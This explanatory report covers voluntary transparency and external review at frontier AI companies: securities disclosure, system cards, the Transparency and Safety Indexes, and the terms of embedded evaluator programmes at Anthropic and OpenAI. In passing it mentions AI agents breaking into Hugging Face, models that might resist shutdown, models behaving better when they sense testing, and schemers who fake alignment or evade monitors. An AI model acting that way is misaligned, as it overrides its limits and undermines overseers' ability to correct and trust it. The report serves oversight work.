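# Transparency and voluntary external review at private AI companies: why they are rare and whether they spread

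## Private AI companies, their disclosures and their outside reviewers

Transparency at an artificial intelligence (AI) company is the release of information about its models, practices and risks to people outside it. External review is an examination of those models, claims or practices by people whom the company does not employ and who reach their own conclusions. Both terms are used mostly about frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. These companies decide most of what the public learns. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted in November 2026 that details about the technology and its risks had come primarily from the AI companies.

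Outsiders have tested some models for years, usually in the days or weeks before a launch. In the autumn of 2026 two companies went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access", meaning access to tools, documents and staff close to that of the company's own risk assessors. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would examine its systems from inside the company. Such people are usually called embedded evaluators, though OpenAI prefers "embedded assessors". Both steps were voluntary in the narrow sense that no law required them, but OpenAI, at least, was under heavy pressure. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over the summer, and according to ITPro's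 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, politics had forced the company to act.

### Two senses of "private"

"Private" can mean that no government owns a company or that its shares are not publicly traded. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are private only in the first sense. Anthropic was private in both senses until November 2026, when it listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, the parent of Elon Musk's AI business, had set the previous record when it listed in June. OpenAI had not listed when Anthropic's prospectus came to light, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* suggested that the sale could become a benchmark for valuing OpenAI.

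In the United States, a stock market listing brings legal duties to disclose, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, sets out in *Public Companies*. A public company files an annual report with audited accounts (Form 10-K), three quarterly reports with unaudited accounts (Form 10-Q), notices of major events (Form 8-K) and a proxy statement describing the matters up for shareholder vote. The SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) explains that the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the financial information in the annual and quarterly reports. Anyone can read the filings online for free.

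An unlisted company has to disclose much less than a listed one. If it sells shares under Regulation D, a common exemption for private fundraising, it only has to file a notice with the SEC on Form D, and some other exempt sales require no SEC filing at all. An unlisted company with more than $10 million in assets must register with the SEC and begin reporting once 2,000 people, or 500 people who are not accredited investors, hold a class of its shares, but it can leave out those who got their shares under an employee compensation plan. A company can therefore grow very large without publishing its finances. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, but the public could not read that figure in its prospectus until that autumn. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the commentator thezvi, reproduces the figure.

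The public learns little from any of this about whether a model is safe. The SEC's examples of events that require a Form 8-K include signing or ending a major contract, an acquisition, a change of accountant and the departure of a director, but not a model deceiving its testers. Securities law exists to protect investors, so companies describe dangers in their filings as risks to the share price.

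Anthropic's prospectus is about as frank as such documents get. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* found warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist being shut down. But the warnings are mostly general. As NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the text, the company cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, and its brand and operating results could suffer if it manages safety badly. An investor who wants to know how often a particular model misbehaved, in which test and under what safeguards, has to look in other documents, which securities law does not govern. An outside auditor must examine a listed company's accounts, but securities law requires no comparable examination of its safety claims. A listing therefore changes little about how openly a company reports on safety or whether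 outsiders review it.

### What the companies publish

The best-known safety document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe the tests it ran, the model's limits and its safeguards. Most of those tests are evaluations. An evaluator gives the model a series of questions or staged situations and analyses the responses for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, or bad conduct, such as lying. System cards often give the results with little explanation of how the testers reached them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared such reports with a reporting checklist called STREAM. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another.

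A safety framework is a standing policy, not specific to any one model, in which a company commits to evaluating its models for severe risks and reducing the risks it finds. METR described the components of an early type, the "responsible scaling policy", in September 2023, and its February 2025 list included the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. To find out whether a company kept its commitments for a given model, a reader has to look at the system card.

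Risk reports are newer and more ambitious. A risk report is a written argument, with evidence, about how much danger a developer's models pose, so outsiders can challenge its evidence or its reasoning. Anthropic issued one in February 2026 and another in August, with separate sections on AI that automates AI research, on chemical and biological weapons, and on misalignment, which is a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend. Evaluators can write risk reports too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its Frontier Risk Report, for which METR gained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

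Companies also write incident reports after something has gone wrong. These may cover a model's misconduct inside the company as well as harm to others. The public sees only some of these cases. METR's Frontier Risk Report used incidents from public documents and others that companies had reported to METR privately.

When a company writes any of these four kinds of document, it chooses what to test and what to leave out. The contents may still be true, but a reader who doubts a system card usually has little way to check it.

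### Disclosure and review at one launch

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates the difference between transparency and external review. Whatever OpenAI told the public about Astra's abilities and safeguards was transparency. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, provided external review by examining Astra before the release and drawing its own conclusions.

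SecureBio also disclosed that it had worked under poor conditions. NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to an evaluation period of five business days, but SecureBio got only four and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for minimum working conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Readers of a system card that mentions "external testing" only in a line would not know how short the evaluation was.

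Transparency and external review can exist without each other. A company may publish hundreds of pages that nobody outside has verified. It may also admit reviewers but bind them to silence, so that only the company benefits from their second opinion. Some early reviews came close to this second case. METR examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in March 2023. When people began to call this an audit, METR objected that the exercises were informal pilots or research collaborations, done under a non-disclosure agreement, and did not amount to meaningful oversight.

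Outsiders can review a model without the company's cooperation. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, from March 2023 to September 2026. It wrote three without the developer's involvement, all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The other twelve were partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The list leaves out METR's broader risk assessments, in which Google and Meta took part, but it gives a fair idea of how few companies regularly invite outsiders to review a model at launch.

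A reviewer who works without the developer can test only what the company has already released. Testing just before a launch, with the developer's help, has less obvious drawbacks, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three. First, a company may run a model internally long before it sells it, and some of the worst accidents could happen then. Second, much of the risk lies in the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and testing the model alone will not reveal that. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research contends that final testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It hopes to do embedded work itself and so has an interest in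 the conclusion, but that does not weaken its point about timing.

### The reviewers

The field of outside AI review is small, and the same few names recur. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. It studies how much models can do on their own and whether companies could lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it acknowledges that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free use of their models. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded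 Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its people to spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's training. SecureBio studies biological risk. Besides its work on Astra, it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

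Unlike all of these, the UK AI Security Institute is part of a government. It tests frontier models with public money, and METR counts it as a partner.

Commercial firms have joined the outside reviewers more recently. The consulting company Accenture is working with Anthropic through Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models while they are still in training. ITPro describes OpenAI's own researchers as the "primary audience" for the findings, which makes Goodfire more like a technical adviser than an inspector. Whether such reviewers can be independent depends on money and the terms of access. The nonprofit reviewers also have ties to the companies.

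### Habits, pledges, laws and norms

People who ask whether external review will spread are generally asking whether it will become a norm, meaning a practice that companies follow because other companies follow it and expect it of them. A company following a norm would be tempted to stop if the others stopped, and it loses some standing if it stops first. Habits, pledges and laws don't depend on other companies in this way. A company that would go on publishing system cards even after every rival had stopped has a habit. A chief executive's public promise is a pledge, which the company may keep or break on its own, and a law binds a company whatever its competitors do.

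When two companies act alike, it can be hard to tell from outside whether one is copying the other or both are responding to the same political pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI took in embedded evaluators within about a month of each other, which looks like one company following the other. But both had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of late September 2026 in which six companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and both cited it when they announced their programmes. The accord may therefore explain why they acted alike, even if neither paid any attention to the other.

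The reaction to OpenAI's programme also suggests that AI companies have not yet formed a shared expectation about assessors' access, so OpenAI can hardly be defying one. Researchers complained that the assessors' access was narrow and broke a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations yet exist and that it hoped to help establish some, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The reply is self-serving, but it seems factually right.

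Writing a standard down does not create a norm either. AEF-1 existed when SecureBio tested Astra, and SecureBio could point to the gap between 20 days and four. But evaluators had adopted the standard and OpenAI had not, and nothing in the episode suggests that OpenAI expected its rivals to think less of it. System cards are probably the closest to an established norm among the practices described here, but companies agree far more on publishing them than on what they should contain.

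Three questions follow. Why do companies that could open their safety evidence to outsiders so seldom do it? What would have to be true for one company's example to lead others to do the same? And does a review change what the company does?

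## How much AI companies disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have graded AI companies on how much they publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which the companies and their customers build products. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company a score out of 100. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Some companies disclosed less in 2025, but the averages overstate how much disclosure rose and fell, because the researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies.

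### How the Transparency Index works

A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies out of 100. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about one piece of information. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators are about what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its abilities and risks. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

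*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades companies on 100 questions, which a company can answer in its own report. The researchers publish these reports, so a company can earn points by disclosing information for the first time. They contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports from public information for six more that they thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI, and did not grade the rest. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to submit a report. One company said its team was too busy.

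Two researchers score every answer separately, then settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025 they initially agreed in 89.4% of cases. Each company then sees its draft scores and can correct them or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. One of the researchers took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper says the scores were already final by then.

Scoring by hand shows how strict the questions are. One indicator is whether the developer runs a public bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) that covers the model. OpenAI got the point because it described its scheme in detail, while Anthropic got none because it left out key terms of its own.

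The other covers the type and amount of the main hardware used to build the model. In 2024 Meta answered "16000 NVIDIA A100s", which gives both. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. That gives the type but not the amount, since 1,000 chips running for ten months and 10,000 chips running for one month would both produce roughly that total. Meta therefore did not disclose everything required in 2025, even though it published a precise number.

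### Three editions compared

Much of the rise from 37 to 58 came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers used only public information. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, mainly because they had been asked.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same, and 55 were new. The researchers also made the scoring stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. The researchers also graded Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four scored 32 or less. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

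Six companies appear in all three editions, which at least removes the problem of the changing list.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |

All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but their average was still higher in 2025 (43) than in 2023 (36). Meta and OpenAI went from being the two most open of the six to the two least open.

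The best evidence that companies are disclosing less is that some have stopped publishing information they used to publish, which new scoring rules cannot explain. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider in 2025, after naming Microsoft Azure in 2024. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, although it was still one of the highest scorers. Meta released Llama 4 without the kind of technical report it had published for Llama 2.

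Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year. Mistral, a French developer, fell further, from 55 to 18. The researchers had earlier graded Mistral on a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone could download, but in 2025 they graded it on one whose weights it did not release. Mistral also did not write its own report that year, which probably lowered its score.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%.

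IBM, by contrast, scored 95, the highest in any edition, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, shared last place with 14. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators about what goes into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none of them. So a company can disclose these things. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only $10 million, and the developers thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. IBM's example is therefore weaker evidence about what a frontier developer could publish without revealing much valuable information.

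### What companies hide, and from whom

Companies disclose the least about their training data. On average, they satisfied 15% of the indicators covering basic facts about it, such as its size and languages. The averages were also low for computing power (26%), how much people use the models (25%) and the models' effects on the economy (29%). Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. None of the 13 said how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorization.

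All 13 companies published their terms of use and a log of changes to their models. Customers need these documents, and terms of use can also help the company in court. Twelve companies published test results on what their models could do, but only four published risk results when they released the model. Good capability results help sell a model, while risk results may invite lawsuits.

The large frontier developers had similar scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suspect that big companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. If they are right, such a ranking can keep large companies from falling too far behind but won't make them try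 to lead.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest. These four (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two consumer companies (Meta and Midjourney). Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it wants to know about the model's training data and tests. An ordinary chatbot user has little use for such details.

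That explanation is plausible, but the sample is small, and the comparison is not quite fair because all four business sellers wrote their own reports. Companies that did so scored about twice as high as the others. Self-reporting can't account for the whole gap, though, because Google, OpenAI and Meta did it too and averaged only about 36. Amazon sells to businesses but scored 39, much like the other big developers. The three high scorers are all outside the Frontier Model Forum, so their distance from the frontier may matter as much as their customers.

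### A high score without a check

The researchers award a point if an answer is specific enough, without judging whether it is true. IBM, for instance, reported a score for its Granite model on each of several kinds of harmful content. It also published the code and prompts, so an outsider could rerun those tests. No other company made its risk tests reproducible in this way.

Outside review barely affects the total either. Two of the 100 indicators are about outsiders who evaluate a model's risks, and both measure whether the company discloses who they are. As the indicators are worded, OpenAI could satisfy them by naming SecureBio, regardless of whether SecureBio had four days with the model or twenty.

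Companies with similar total scores can disclose different amounts about safety. In 2025, OpenAI scored 35 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 32. DeepSeek earned much of its score by describing how it built its model, satisfying 44% of the indicators on computing power and 75% of those on the model's basic properties. OpenAI satisfied none in either category. But OpenAI satisfied 60% of the indicators on risks, compared with DeepSeek's 20%, and it named outside evaluators while DeepSeek did not.

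### The AI Safety Index

A second ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers conduct as well as disclosure. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, includes nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff collect facts on 37 indicators and send the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the areas they know, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades.

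Anthropic got the highest overall grade in the Safety Index, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Eight of the nine companies are also in the Transparency Index, so readers can compare their disclosure scores with their grades for risk assessment, which includes external testing.

| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 | Safety Index, risk assessment, 2026 |
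|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | F |
| Mistral | 18 | F |
| xAI | 14 | D− |

The two columns cover different models about a year apart, so small differences are not meaningful, but the gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Three of the six risk assessment indicators concern outsiders: whether third parties verify the company's own safety evaluations, whether unaffiliated testers get meaningful access before release, and whether the company pays for reports of flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the experts' views, almost no company obtains genuinely independent review. One comment was that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", and another was that Google DeepMind had "no formal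 audit". Some companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, offered to pay their outside testers. Others said little about whether their testers were free to publish.

These judgements predate the embedded evaluators of autumn 2026, so the comment on Anthropic in particular may be out of date. The grades are also coarse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, although the experts thought OpenAI's outside testing was more varied than Anthropic's. A few indicators elsewhere in the Index measure something other than openness or safety. Companies get credit on one for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

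Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. xAI, which had answered before, did not. The previous edition also had five respondents. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called that turnout "a win for transparency". The institute cannot check the answers. It says it must assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation.

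Companies can disclose more while weakening their promises. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks before the Summer 2026 edition. A ranking based only on disclosure would have counted this as progress, but all of them except xAI had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

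### Missing and late system cards

Safety results are most useful at a model's release, when customers are deciding whether to use it. One indicator in the 2025 Transparency Index requires a company to test for risks before release and publish the results with the model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI satisfied it. The other nine companies did not, but that count does not distinguish those that published late from those that never published.

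By 2026 at least one of the nine, Meta, disclosed much more than it had for Llama 4 a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets cite a safety report of at least 70 pages on Meta's Muse Spark, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the same sheets record no mention of tests for biological, chemical or cyber dangers.

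Companies also differ in how much they report about outside evaluations. In 2025 five of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index named the parties they had contracted to evaluate risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not. A year later, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 described work by SecureBio, Apollo Research, the security firm Irregular and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 described a simulated attack on a corporate network, run by the UK institute. Google's documents for Gemini 3.1 Pro described third-party tests in several areas of risk.

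Even when a model card is published on time, the company's own staff may already have been using the model. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

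## What makes a review independent

A company can name an outside tester in a system card without telling readers how independent the tester was. The tester may have chosen its own questions or answered the company's, and its contract may have stopped it from publishing a bad result.

Anthropic described what a good reviewer needs when it announced METR's embedded team in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic wants reviewers to have enough expertise to notice when an evaluation fails, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. It also wants them to be financially and operationally independent of the company, to have access to information about how it trained its models and how its safeguards work, and to be free to publish.

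These conditions are reasonable but so broad that two companies could both claim to meet them on very different terms. Seven narrower questions are easier to check: who picks the reviewer, who sets the scope, what the reviewer can see, whom it may interview, who pays, who can redact the report (remove passages before publication), and who decides whether to publish it.

### What a wrong answer does to a review

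AI companies currently pick their own reviewers, which worries experts, as Reuters noted. A company can choose a reviewer whose standards happen to be low, or stop inviting a strict one. The reviews as a group would then be too favorable even if every reviewer were honest.

A veto over publication has a similar effect. If a company can block a report, the public mostly sees the favourable ones and can't tell how many others there were. Anthropic still has this power over reviewers at the lowest of its three levels of access. SecureBio is at that level, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of part of the August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period makes some sense for a reviewer that has never handled a company's secrets, but it also gives the reviewer a reason to be agreeable, since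 the company decides who gets more access and freedom.

Scope matters because a reviewer can answer a narrow question correctly and miss a danger outside it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's outside testing as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. For GPT-5, this testing covered how long the model could work alone, whether it schemed, and how well it could plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. But all of these questions were about the model, so a team with that assignment would have had no reason to ask whether OpenAI's staff monitored it properly.

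Even a willing company may hand over an incomplete record. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, over three visits. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Both organisations praised the access they eventually got, but if they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on a partial record.

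More access also gives reviewers more to read. Jacob Krell, a cybersecurity executive at Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He may be too pessimistic, since a small team can concentrate on the largest risks. But he is right that a lack of findings in some area doesn't show that the team looked there.

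Interviews help a reviewer find out what nobody wrote down. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first pilot risk report, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and conversations with key employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "tell you what you're missing". They are less likely to do so if the company chooses who speaks or sends someone to listen. Anthropic and OpenAI have both negotiated with evaluators over how to prevent leaks, and one measure discussed was having company employees observe embedded teams at work. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews.

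A financial interest in a company can bias even an honest reviewer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn about assessors who rely on one company's contracts, own its shares or hope to work there later. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud.

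METR's rule against taking payment for evaluations guards against this, and the rule also applied to the Hugging Face investigation, according to CNBC (2026). METR can afford to refuse payment because it receives large donations, which few other evaluators could count on. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

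Redaction is the hardest of the seven to judge, because companies often have good reasons for it. A description of how a model got past its monitors could help an attacker, and training details could help a rival. But those details may also be the evidence for the reviewer's conclusion, and if the company removes them, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. If the reviewer can't say that something was removed, readers won't know they are relying on trust.

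METR (2026) found a partial solution when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It footnoted each of the five redactions and judged Anthropic's reason for it. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted the labels but noted that one of the passages was only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, includes a short statement for a similar purpose, saying that the redactions hid nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted.

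### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

The table applies the seven questions to the two embedded programmes of autumn 2026. The answers for Anthropic come from Infobae, Reuters, CNBC and Clubic (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Those for OpenAI come from Boise State Public Radio, UA.News (*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*) and Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements at length.

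| Question | Anthropic with METR (October 2026) | OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope? | METR, which can assess risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it. Apollo tests four claims. METR studies one large training run and sets its own priorities within it |
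| What can the reviewer see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assessment needs, such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records |
| Whom may it interview? | Employees, who may share information as they would with a colleague, except in the barred categories | For Apollo, employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo can suggest others |
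| Who pays? | METR planned to use its own money | METR takes no payment for evaluations |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic, in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it agrees | OpenAI, for confidential information. Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
| Who decides on publication? | METR. Anthropic has no veto | The assessors, after OpenAI's redactions |

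Both companies do badly on who picks the reviewer. Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can choose its reviewers and dismiss them.

On most of the other questions, METR has better terms at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI. METR can follow a lead from one subject to another, while Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods it has agreed on with OpenAI. Anthropic can redact only in predefined categories, which are much narrower than "confidential information", since that covers most of what happens inside a company.

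OpenAI may share more in one respect, since it lists source code among the things assessors can receive, while Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR. The lists are too short to compare properly, but withholding the architecture could matter because, for example, a model designed to do more of its reasoning in numbers instead of readable words would be harder to monitor. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

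The companies have some reason to fear leaks. The nonprofit METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026 in its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems from outside. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The six METR staff embedded at Anthropic work under binding agreements and don't share what they learn with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents METR's other experts from checking the team's reasoning against the confidential evidence.

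These terms came out of a dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters, citing unnamed sources in an investigation carried by The Indian Express, reported that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve whole reports.

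By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and a week later it announced that it had no veto over METR. The bargaining suggests that the companies' general promises left the most important terms open, and that evaluators can negotiate better ones, at least if they are as well known as METR.

### Redactions, approved contacts and attestation

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors on 22 September, about two months before it signed agreements with the four organisations. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts, wrote them. The principles rest on two definitions, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately, and it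 must state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether the evidence in a safety case is sound and whether the team followed the safety case's conditions. It also wants them to check whether training rewards a model for deception or for gaming its tests. These are good questions, and some concern the company's conduct as well as its models. OpenAI would let assessors test its safeguards with "grey box" access, which generally means seeing some of a system's inner workings but not all.

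OpenAI's principles on procedure are more mixed. OpenAI wants the company and the assessor to agree on scope and access before testing begins, and assessors to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors control their findings, but the company can request redactions and gets time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often give software makers the same grace period, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But a report that OpenAI had ignored its own procedure would not help attackers, so delaying it would mainly spare OpenAI embarrassment. In October, METR called for timely publication.

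Apollo's agreement shows how the principles work in practice. Its six researchers will test whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control and whether tough tests can provoke such behaviour. They will also look for attempts at subversion when OpenAI uses the models internally, and assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. They can examine training data, the rewards models received and their written reasoning, and can question intermediate versions of a model. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess.

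OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. It can also refuse to share information if doing so would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to do either merely because something is unfavourable. But much of the evidence about how a model behaves could plausibly count as intellectual property, so these promises depend heavily on OpenAI's good faith. Apollo's main protection is that it can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

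The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless it establishes the fact independently or gets an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI that the information is correct. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records or if OpenAI attested to it. Otherwise, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to attest and how this limited its conclusions.

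There is a case for this rule, because employees misremember things and may not know the whole story, and a company will find it harder to disown a formal statement than an informal remark. But the rule is weakest when the information is most damaging, because the company then has the most reason to decline to attest. It may also expose the employee. If Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to a detail that only a few approved people could have known, OpenAI may well guess who told Apollo. An engineer who understands this may decide not to mention the monitoring system at all.

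### "Employee-like access"

On 12 September, Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access". Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the November terms were nothing like that. By her reading, only two of the four organisations could really talk to employees, and none could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz was glad that the programme existed and thought the four organisations well chosen, but he concluded that it fell short of the pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord but not Altman's promise.

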